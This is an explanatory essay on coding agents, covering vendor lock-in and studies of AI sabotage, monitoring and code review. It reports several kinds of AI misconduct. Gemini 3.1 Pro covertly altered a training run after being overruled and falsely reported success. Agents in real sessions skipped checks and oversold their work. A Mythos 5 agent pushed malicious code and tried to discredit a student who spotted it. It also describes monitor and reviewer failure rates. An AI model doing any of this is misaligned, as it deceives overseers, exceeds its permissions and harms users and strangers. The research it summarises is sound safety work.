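Twist and Zhang found that agents rarely add new packages to existing projects. But the agents' code imported outside libraries in 5,823 pull requests, and each additional use of a library makes it a little harder to replace.

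Custom code does not end dependence. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that a company that builds with AI depends on AI infrastructure instead of a finished application, and that the infrastructure is easier to replace because several providers offer similar capabilities and the company keeps its code. That seems right as long as the company can switch agents, but *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* warns that switching may become harder if a company fits its instructions, tests and working habits to one AI platform.

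Agents could also make leaving a vendor cheaper. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moved an old system to new technology one feature at a time. It used an average of 1.46 million input tokens (units of text) for a simple feature and 9.06 million for a complex one. At the study's prices, input and output together cost about $8 per simple feature and $46 per complex one. This was a single case, and the figures leave out the cost of having people check the results. Switching vendors would also require transferring data and perhaps paying for both services for a while. But if agents can do most of the rewriting, the $60,000 in the email example could fall considerably.

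### Making it cheaper to leave

A company can tell the agent which implementation it prefers. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, all the existing code contradicted what the researchers wanted. The agent did what they wanted in 59 of 60 trials when a written rule said it took priority over that code, compared with 38 with a code sample and none without guidance. In four open-source projects, adding a rule to the agent's standing instructions raised the number of successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

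Specific rules work better than appeals to fairness. Zhang and colleagues tested several instructions on a set of prompts that included many known to make models replace the service already in the code. Telling the models to keep that service cut replacements from about 30% to 10%, while asking them to be fair and objective raised the rate to about 44%.

Nobody has yet shown that written rules work as well for choosing vendors as for style. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) is a registered plan for a related study of Claude Code and Codex. The study will compare mild preferences, prohibitions and lists of allowed packages, and check whether the agents tell the user about each package they add.

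Another measure is to put a thin layer around the vendor, so that one file of the company's own code calls the email service and the rest of the program calls that file. Changing vendors then means rewriting one file instead of 40 places. If that cuts the cost of leaving from $60,000 to $15,000, the largest price rise the company would tolerate falls from $20,000 a year to $5,000. The data would still be in the vendor's format, so the company should also keep a copy that other tools can read. The layer makes features that only one vendor offers harder to use, and it may not be worth the trouble for a small program. Agents will probably use the layer if the code they are extending already does, but examples elsewhere in the program had so little influence that the standing instructions should mention it too.

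Finally, the team can record why it uses each service. Code shows what earlier developers chose but rarely why, and Zhu and colleagues recommend preserving the reasons and priorities along with the code. If a note says that the company picked the email service only because it already had an account, the next developer or agent can see that nothing technical prevents a change. A person should confirm any reason the agent supplies. When Twist and colleagues asked models which libraries and languages were best for a project, the answers poorly predicted what the same models then used.

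## Would an AI agent sabotage code on purpose?

Sabotage requires a purpose, and an agent that keeps choosing its maker's cloud service may only be repeating its training data. Current models can sabotage code deliberately. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly did so in 11 of 20 runs of one simulated conflict with its developers. Outside such simulations, the misconduct researchers have found consists of agents skipping checks or breaking rules, mostly to get a task done. There seems to be no public case of an agent weakening its user's software on its own initiative through choices that looked reasonable, though such a case would be hard to recognise.

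### Ability and propensity

A model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic assesses these two things separately in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), so the overall risk is roughly

*chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds*

A model's propensity to sabotage code is how often it tries. Whether an attempt succeeds depends on the model's ability and the safeguards around it. Suppose a model tries to sabotage one patch in 10,000, and one attempt in ten succeeds. A company that merges 100,000 of its patches a year can expect one successful sabotage a year. A propensity this low is nearly impossible to measure directly, since 200 test runs would have only a 2% chance of including an attempt. Researchers therefore either tell a model to sabotage code, which measures ability, or give it a reason to, which measures propensity only in that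 situation.

Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) was an early test of whether one model could slip bugs past another that reviewed its code. The attacker succeeded only if it planted several consequential bugs that stayed in the codebase for a simulated two weeks without prompting a closer look. It succeeded about 10% of the time against Claude 3 Opus as reviewer and about 1% against the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had set rules that favoured the attacker, and did not consider either result a strong sign of danger. Both models are far less capable than current ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

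### Simulated conflicts

In a 2025 experiment, a researcher gave Claude Sonnet 4 programming exercises and a reason to do them badly. In one version, the model was instructed to serve American interests, and the company then announced by email that it was abandoning its "America-first" approach. In the other, the model learned that a new AI would replace it as soon as it finished. The researcher ran each of the eight exercises 100 times in both versions. The model often sabotaged its code, but so clumsily that the sabotage was easy to spot.

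The researcher then tried a much weaker motive. Claude first chose between pairs of large companies 50,000 times, which produced a ranking of 100 companies by how much it seemed to like them. It then did the same exercises with a different company's name in the copyright notice each time. There was almost no correlation (0.03) between its liking for a company and the share of tests its code passed, and no relationship with the code's speed or memory use. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment did not measure security, so it would have missed code that passed every test but was easier to attack. It also covered only one model, and CrowdStrike's results suggest that irrelevant context can affect the security of DeepSeek-R1's code.

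*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate simulation, in which a model has spent two months as the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team uses training to remove chosen concepts from other models' internal workings, and it now wants to remove concepts connected with introspection. Earlier messages show that the agent objected because a model trained this way could no longer say that it withdrew its consent. The project lead has overruled the agent, restricted where it can post, and scheduled the training run.

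In the main case, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the run openly, its colleagues would restart it. Gemini instead secretly altered the run so that nothing was removed, then reported a routine success. It admitted what it had done only after the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved material and whether the summary left anything out. It added that it had hidden its actions to avoid detection.

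Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Another AI judged whether the model had interfered without permission and whether it had told the team.

| Model | Covert sabotage (of 20 runs) | Disclosed interference (of 20 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 |
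| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

Kimi's one covert act was fairly mild. The model made a backup without permission and did not mention it. Openly overriding the team was much more common, and every model did it at least twice. Open overrides are still misconduct, but the team knows about them and can undo them.

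These rates are rough. With 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of covert sabotage in this scenario could be from about 34% to 74%. A model that covertly sabotaged one run in ten would have a 12% chance of showing none in 20 runs, so the zeros don't rule out an occasional attempt. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models, because they were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This probably inflated Gemini's rate, but it can't be the whole explanation, because they adjusted the scenario on Opus 4.5 too, and it never sabotaged the run covertly.

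Gemini may also have been role-playing. In 12 of its 20 runs, more than for any other model, it mentioned that the situation might be a test. It covertly sabotaged seven of those 12 runs and four of the other eight, so voicing the suspicion made little difference. However, it could have had the same suspicion in the other eight without mentioning it.

The results offer little support for judging a model by its country of origin. Models from four American and two Chinese developers overrode the team openly, and the model that did serious covert damage was American. The results also don't show sabotage through choices between equivalent implementations, because Gemini changed what the training run did. The team could have discovered this by comparing the material the run used with the material the team had approved.

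### Misconduct in real coding sessions

We can't learn from simulations how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. In 2026, researchers searched 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, from the public SWE-chat collection and their own work, for two kinds of misconduct. In "monitor evasion", the agent weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission. In "overselling", it leads the user to believe that the work is more complete or better tested than it is.

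An AI judge checked each transcript against detailed written criteria, and a second AI challenged every case the first called severe. Severe meant that the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into live use. The researchers found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. These percentages can't be added because one session may contain both.

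In one case of overselling, an agent took over its user's decisions. It had to interview the user about a planned feature, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each one and recorded these choices as the user's decisions, in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user then asked where the answers had come from. Nobody reading the later patches could have told that the user had never made those decisions.

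Neither percentage measures how often agents commit sabotage. The criteria for evading a monitor did not require concealment, so an agent that disabled a faulty test and openly said so could count. An agent that planted a vulnerability would not count toward either percentage if it followed every rule and made no false claims. The motives were also mostly mundane. In severe cases of monitor evasion, agents often reasoned that a change was too small to justify the full procedure, or that skipping a check was "pragmatic".

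The true frequency of monitor evasion could be higher or lower than 1.9%. Almost half of the severe cases came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit rules about review. But many sessions had no review for the agent to evade. If only a quarter of sessions had one, the rate among those sessions would be 7.6%. The researchers also left out behaviour that was too hard to establish, such as laziness. They advise against comparing models, because different models did different tasks.

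An agent that skips tests and review to finish sooner makes sabotage easier to miss, even if it has no intent to sabotage. Companies rely on these checks to catch bad code from any cause, so skipping them removes that protection against every flaw in the patch.

### The AI Security Institute incident

AISI's July 2026 test, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, compared two cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and counted 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, spread across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

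In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to solve its challenge with a supply-chain attack. It submitted a malicious pull request to a public open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Fake supporters probably put similar pressure on the maintainer in the xz Utils attack. According to SC Media (2026), Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware, and the agent responded by trying to cover its tracks and discredit Demir. The maintainer refused the code.

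The agent also contacted people and tried to persuade them to run malicious code, and left instructions where it thought other AI systems might follow them. It left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had created. The nine Mythos 5 runs were therefore not independent, so nine out of 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would do this.

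AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. Its investigation has found no resulting harm outside the test.

The conditions were very different from ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but this can't fully explain the incident, since some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

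It is also uncertain how far the agent recognised that it was acting against real people, according to a passage from AISI's technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered whether its environment was real, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

A similar doubt applies to four incidents in evaluations that another company built for Anthropic. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic has agreed to an independent METR investigation of the four incidents and plans to examine the AISI transcripts too. An agent that mistook real people for fictional ones would be less malicious than one that knew they were real, but it would still be dangerous because it acted without making sure.

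At least one agent has pressured a maintainer outside any test. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that submitted a pull request to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. After a maintainer rejected the request, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed.

The AISI incident was not sabotage by equivalent choice, because the code was overtly malicious. The agent also attacked strangers rather than weakening the software of the people it worked for, and it did so to complete the task AISI had given it. AISI found no separate, hidden goal.

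The incident is still relevant to ordinary coding, because an agent that cares too much about finishing can do harm without a hidden goal. Suppose the agent building the weekly sales email finds that its tests fail because its access key is too limited. It could work out which permission is missing, or ask for a key with full access. An agent too focused on passing the tests might choose full access, just as a saboteur would.

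### Why Anthropic rates the risk as low

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that a code backdoor meant for later models would be hard to plant well. The backdoor would have to be hard for people to notice, much easier for later models to find, and a large addition to any vulnerabilities already in the code. That would probably take careful planning, many attempts, or both.

Anthropic also listed three protections, each of which it considered moderately strong. First, Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have the necessary goals, and it had not attempted such sabotage in staged tests that gave it a chance to do so in important internal code. Second, monitoring, including checks on pull requests, could catch attempts that were not subtle enough. Third, ordinary security measures, such as limits on network traffic, were a further defence if a backdoor got in.

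Anthropic thinks monitoring would work even if it caught only a small share of attempts, because one discovery would lead the company to look for others. If monitors catch one attempt in ten, a model that makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of being caught at least once. The argument depends on the model needing many attempts, because the same monitors would miss a single backdoor 90% of the time.

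This argument applies less well to equivalent choices than to backdoors, because a model can pick a weak default or an overly broad key without elaborate planning. In its discussion of deliberate underperformance, Anthropic concedes that when the opportunity is obvious, a model might not reason about it at all, so monitors would have nothing to find. However, one weak default will rarely cause a catastrophe, and these reports cover only catastrophic risks. A "low" rating therefore does not mean that an ordinary company is unlikely to receive weak code.

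The August 2026 report has a more formal structure. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through it claim by claim. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds, and for each it considers

*probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's assessment | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
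|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, but limited to particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Much of this depends on the further claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term for the ability to intentionally undermine its oversight, for example by planning or carrying out sabotage without leaving evidence that monitors would find. If models lack this ability, a record without serious incidents is good evidence that they are not secretly trying to do harm.

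The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a dangerous model is to reveal itself. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is disposed to sabotage its developer. A clean record lowers that chance to about 0.05% (one in 2,000) if such a model would reveal itself 95% of the time, but only to about 0.5% (one in 200) if it would reveal itself half the time.

Anthropic's rating of the risk has risen as its models have become more capable. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic described the risk from Claude Opus 4 as very low but not completely negligible, and in February 2026 it said much the same of Opus 4.6. In April it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as still very low, but "higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview was much more capable than those models and worked with more autonomy. It had also shown a willingness to misbehave to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases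 earlier versions had concealed what they did.

The summary of the June system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 first described the risk as "low", which Anthropic (2026) later corrected to "very low". The August report raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The company's formal argument still supported a "very low" rating, but it chose the higher one because it had become less certain. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the AISI incident.

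Anthropic also narrowed what it was rating. The February report included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but from April onwards Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes". That alone should lower the rating, so the increase is slightly more significant than it looks.

### Outside reviews and criticism

METR reviewed Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 twice, using versions of the sabotage report dated 11 February and 3 March. For the first review, METR (2026) had an unredacted copy. In the second, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident in this conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

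That last reason may be weaker for newer models. The AISI incident involved Mythos 5, which is more capable than Opus 4.6, but it happened in a test with safeguards off, so it does not contradict the good record in ordinary use. We can't tell from METR's two reviews whether the August rating is right, because both the models and the argument had changed by then. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the authority to request an outside review of the August report, had not done so.

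Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's openness and thinks current models probably lack strong covert capabilities. But much of the evidence comes from evaluations, and a model with such capabilities might recognise an evaluation and behave differently. Misalignment that appears only in particular situations could also be worse than Anthropic assumes, since those might be situations where the model is confident that nobody is testing it.

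Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misconduct. In one evaluation, Claude had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic learned of this only from a later review, begun after OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is a strong objection to relying on a clean record, though Claude seems to have made no effort to hide its actions in those cases. Anthropic's checking failed, and the company can improve it without solving the harder problem of a model that conceals its aims.

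Anthropic thinks its safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from misalignment that is present in most situations but still unknown. Mowshowitz objects that such misalignment would already have escaped detection, so there is little reason to expect the safeguards to work against it. The safeguards could still help somewhat, because a limit on what a program can access works even if nobody suspects the model that wrote it.

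Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's list of eight routes to catastrophe as useful, but not as proof that other routes are safe, because Anthropic had thought about these eight and prepared for them. The August report also leaves out harm that a model causes through sloppiness. Mowshowitz considers this a mistake because most of the damage in the OpenAI case was incidental. This is probably the most important gap for companies that use coding agents. The misconduct found in real sessions came mainly from agents in a hurry, and a company with a weak codebase has to make the same repairs whether or not the agent meant harm.

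Newer evidence makes the claim about covert capabilities harder to defend. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception, but that the model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and at completing covert side tasks. AISI has also reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These findings don't show that models have become more inclined to sabotage code, but they make a clean record weaker evidence that models are not so inclined. In the example above, the chance that a dangerous model would reveal itself falls from 95% towards 50%.

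## Does review catch deliberate sabotage?

Review often misses sabotage, at least when the reviewer has no reason to expect it. In the only large experiment with people, 94% of unassisted developers let an agent put malicious code into their project. AI reviewers did much better in a separate benchmark, missing between 9% and 14% of planted flaws, but the researchers had told them what kind of flaw to look for. In both cases the code contained something a careful reader could have recognised as harmful. Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers catch an agent that deliberately picks the worse of two reasonable options.

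### Five hours with a sabotaging agent

In *Coding With "Enemy"* (Ye et al., 2026), each developer worked for about five hours with an agent that was secretly carrying out a harmful task. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or MiniMax-M2.7.

Researchers at Northeastern University had 107 developers build an online shop in Python with an AI coding agent, according to *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership. The work had five stages, each with automated tests to pass. Meanwhile, the agent tried to make the shop send personal data, invented for the experiment, to an outside internet address. Of the developers, 70% had more than three years' coding experience and 86% reported a security-related background, so they should have been better than most at spotting the sabotage.

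Nineteen of the developers also had a safety monitor, a cheaper AI model that watched the agent and displayed warnings.

| | No monitor | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 88 | 19 |
| Malicious code ended up in the project | 83 (94%) | 12 (63%) |
| after a correct warning | – | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| after no warning | – | 3 of 3 |

Summaries of the study tend not to separate these groups. Vaughan (2026), in *Coding with the Enemy*, applies the 94% figure to all 107 developers, but it covers only the 88 who had no monitor. Across all 107, the malicious code got in 95 times (89%). The 56% figure is much less certain because it comes from only 16 sessions. The true share could be from about 33% to 77%.

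One of these developers did ask about an outside web address in the code, got a routine-sounding explanation from the agent, and approved it.

Ye and colleagues say the failures occurred because developers read little of the code, the agent had a plausible explanation, and developers trusted the agent too much. Of the nine who accepted the code after a correct warning, six had barely reviewed it. One participant told the researchers, "I’m always used to clicking approve directly".

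Trust went up during the sabotage. On a five-point scale, the developers' average trust in coding agents rose from 3.52 before the session to 3.71 after it, and fell to 2.98 once the researchers revealed what the agent had done. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership thinks developers were judging the agent by whether its tests passed. The 11 who caught the sabotage had started with less trust than the 94 who missed it (3.18 compared with 3.56), so some initial suspicion may help. But the difference is small, and 11 people are too few to say much about. (Two of the 107 are missing from this comparison.)

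According to the newsletter, seniority also gave no protection, since 67% of the nine developers who ignored a correct warning had more than three years' experience. The share in the whole group was 70%, so experience does seem to have made little difference. But only 44% of the nine had a security background, about half the share among all participants. If both figures use the same definition, security training may have helped people take warnings seriously, although this again depends on a handful of developers.

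The monitor was more useful than the 56% suggests. It spotted 16 of 19 attempts, and the malicious code got in far less often than without a monitor. If it had blocked the code instead of warning about it, and nobody had overridden the block, only the three attempts it missed would have succeeded. Most participants (70%) wanted a monitor to propose a repair and wait for approval, 19% wanted it to remove the harmful code and tell them afterwards, and 9% preferred one that only warns. A blocking monitor would also stop honest work whenever it raised a false alarm, so how well developers would accept it depends on how often that happens.

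### How far the result carries over

The experiment doesn't measure how often agents attempt sabotage. Two of the four models refused explicit instructions to do it and complied only after the researchers reworded the request.

The developers also had less at stake than they would at work, because their shop had no real customers and they would not have to answer for a leak. A company might also have a second reviewer or a firewall that blocks unknown addresses, and either could have stopped the data from leaving. But most companies' developers don't have security backgrounds, and few companies have a monitor that is right 16 times out of 19.

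A more important difference is that the malicious code sent personal data to an address that didn't belong in the project, so anyone who read that part carefully could find concrete evidence of a problem. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership concludes that review failed from inattention rather than poor judgement, which seems right for most of these sessions.

Paying attention would help less against a choice between equivalent options such as Dual EC, where the code contained no mistake to find. I would expect even more sabotage of that kind to get through than the 94% here, but this is a guess based on the nature of the code.

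However, one such choice would usually do much less damage than an open channel for customers' data, so an agent might need to make many to do comparable harm.

### Review in everyday work

Outside experiments, many developers also approve things without reading them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. They asked separately about reviewing code and about approving the agent's actions, such as running a command or connecting to an outside service. These actions may have effects that never appear in the patch.

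About half of the developers reported carefully reviewing most or all of the code. Of these 105 developers, 64 (61%) still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Developers scrutinized access to the internet and outside services the least, and 36% often approved it without close review.

Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers review more carefully. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard of more problems and approved more requests. General warnings are therefore unlikely to achieve much. Of the developers surveyed, 69% agreed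 that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents write, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. The sample came from social media, referrals and a paid survey panel, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

Public projects often have no record that a second person looked at a change. Most of the agent pull requests that Singla and colleagues used had no recorded review, and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that only AI agents had reviewed another 23%. People visibly took part in only 16%, though some maintainers may have read patches without commenting.

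Whether code gets reviewed may depend more on how much its contributor submits than on whether an AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source projects for AI research, about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use got a human review. The typical rate for AI-written pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific accounts caused it. The review rate fell below 30% for the accounts that submitted the most, whether or not they showed signs of using AI. In projects that were active throughout the period, the rate for these accounts fell only to about 40%.

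Developers say they are much more careful than this. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Of these, 64.9% initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving them. If they were still unsure, 43.9% would block approval of AI-written code, compared with 19.4% for human-written code.

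These answers could be sincere and still predict behaviour poorly. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code changes. Labelling a change as human-written or AI-written made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. A reviewer who would block a doubtful patch must first notice a reason to doubt it, and most developers in the sabotage experiment did not.

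### AI reviewers

Companies increasingly have another AI do the first review of a patch. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee et al., 2026) tested three AI reviewers on 1,088 attacks in which an AI agent had planted an exploitable flaw in open-source software. The reviewers had to find and repair the flaw, and the researchers then checked whether the attack still worked.

| Reviewer | Attacks that still worked after review |
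|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 9.2% |

Only 28 attacks (2.6%) got past all three, so using several reviewers helps. But if the reviewers' mistakes were independent, the expected number would be

*0.143 × 0.109 × 0.092 × 1,088 ≈ 1.6*

The real figure is about 18 times higher, presumably because some flaws are hard for every model to find. A company that adds a second and third AI reviewer should therefore expect less extra protection than multiplying the reviewers' error rates would suggest.

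Comparing these rates with the 94% doesn't show that AI reviewers are seven to ten times better than people, because the two groups had different tasks. The developers were busy building a shop and had no reason to expect an attack, while the AI reviewers were instructed only to look for exploitable memory errors. Being asked to look for flaws makes a difference to models too, as it did for those that found about 70% of the flaws they had copied themselves. The researchers could also check each planted flaw by running the attack, but no such test would show that an agent had chosen the wrong one of two sound packages.

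Reviewers need to read a patch closely to find harm concentrated in it, and to check the codebase as a whole to find harm spread over many patches.

### Teams of agents

Adding agents does not necessarily add scrutiny. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. In one task, they built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No agent or team could meet both targets, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

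The teams' programs caught a far smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points. A good result on one task is therefore a poor predictor of how a team will behave on another.

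Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix it if they discovered this. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage in the sepsis task, but they explained the results of the news task less well.

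Having agents review one another's work did not consistently solve the problem, whether each coder had a reviewer, the coders reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything. This was true even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped in some cases.

The best results came when the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and also wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The written requirements apparently made agents more cautious in their own parts of the program, but did not make them test more.

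All of these agents were Claude models, and none was trying to sabotage anything, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a team would catch a saboteur. It does give companies a reason to make someone responsible for the whole system. In the email job, one agent might choose the package, another set up the access key, and a third review the sending code. Unless someone has to check what the finished job can access, all three could do their own work properly and still give it far too much access.

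### Directing review at particular changes

Review has stopped real attacks. An open-source maintainer refused an AI agent's malicious code in July 2026, just as Linux maintainers had stopped the flawed patches from Minnesota. The July case was close, though. The student who raised the alarm began to doubt his finding when the agent's fake accounts argued with him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). He confirmed it by running the code in isolation and consulting Claude. The code also came from a stranger, and developers have less reason to be suspicious of an agent they chose themselves.

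Companies can require a person to approve certain kinds of change, such as a new package, a broader permission or a new network destination, instead of relying on general vigilance. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership recommends a similar list, which also includes changes to login and payment code. In the sabotage experiment, a notice that the shop would now contact an unfamiliar address would have shown the problem to developers who weren't reading the code. But nobody has tested such a list against a sabotaging agent, and the developers who ignored the monitor's warnings might have ignored the notice too.

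Directed review makes better use of limited time. A team with 50 hours to review 1,000 patches has three minutes for each. If 50 of the patches add a package, permission or destination, the team can spend an hour on each of them and leave the rest to automated checks.

Experimental evidence suggests that telling reviewers what to look for works. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants, most of them software engineers, 160 lines of code with two security flaws. One was that the code wrote users' passwords to an error log. The other was its use of MD5, an outdated hash function that attackers can break quickly. A hash function scrambles a password so that a website does not have to store the original.

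| Instructions | Found the password leak | Found the outdated hash function |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a general security checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a checklist tailored to the code | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

A simple instruction to look for security problems raised detection from 3% to 46% for the leak and from 21% to 61% for the hash function. The checklists made no significant further difference, even when the researchers had tailored one to the code.

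The hash function is the closest example in these studies to a choice between equivalent options. Login works the same with MD5 as with a safer function, so ordinary tests would pass either way. Most participants noticed the problem, which is encouraging, but 16 of the 41 missed it even though they knew to look for security problems and the code was short. Most of those who explained why said they lacked the knowledge or experience. MD5's weakness was already well known, so reviewers would presumably do worse with an option whose weakness only specialists understood.

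Reviewers already examine patches more closely when they are obviously about security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related pull requests received more than twice as many comments as others, took longer to review and were less likely to be merged. But a saboteur has no reason to describe a patch as security-related. The extra review should therefore depend on what the patch changes rather than on the agent's description. An automatic check can often identify those changes.

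Half of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed already require additional human review for high-risk changes, and 53% restrict what their agents can access. Only 20% log or audit their agents' actions, so the other 80% would have trouble finding out what an agent had done outside the patch.

Directed review works best when the harmful choice adds something to the software. It would miss an email job that sends messages unencrypted because the agent left a default setting unchanged, unless the company also checked default settings. Even when a patch adds a package, the reviewer will probably approve it if it looks reasonable. A company that keeps these approvals in one place could at least look at many of them together.

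## Can sabotage be told from bias or accident?

A single patch rarely shows why its author wrote it. A large number of outputs can at least show that a model writes weaker code for some customers than for others. The best-known evidence of this kind is CrowdStrike's 2025 test of DeepSeek-R1, and tests of newer Chinese models have found partly similar gaps. None of these tests shows that anyone meant to weaken the code, and the gaps are less certain than the headlines suggest.

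### One patch

In 2006 a Debian maintainer removed code from Debian's copy of OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption, because the code seemed to cause warnings in a tool that checks how programs use memory. That code also fed randomness into the generator that OpenSSL used to make keys. Without it, the keys varied almost only with the number the system assigns to each running program, which had about 32,000 possible values. An attacker could work out every likely key in advance and try them all.

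Debian announced the fault in May 2008, about 20 months after it first distributed the faulty version. Until then, the software had encrypted and decrypted messages correctly. Ubuntu and other systems built on Debian had the same fault, and everyone who had made keys on any of these systems had to replace them.

The fault would have been very useful to an intelligence agency, but it was an accident. The best evidence for this is that the maintainer had asked about the change on a public OpenSSL mailing list, and an OpenSSL developer had replied in favour of it. The patch itself would have been the same if a saboteur had used the warnings as an excuse.

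In terms of probability, a patch changes the odds of sabotage as follows:

*odds after reading the patch = odds before × (chance a saboteur would write it ÷ chance an honest author would)*

If both authors are equally likely to write that text, the fraction is 1 and the reader has learned nothing about intent. The Underhanded C Contest in effect rewarded entrants for getting close to 1, since it gave extra points for flaws that looked like innocent errors.

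Investigators can give a model the same job thousands of times, change a single detail, and see whether the flaws become more common, which they can't do with a person.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

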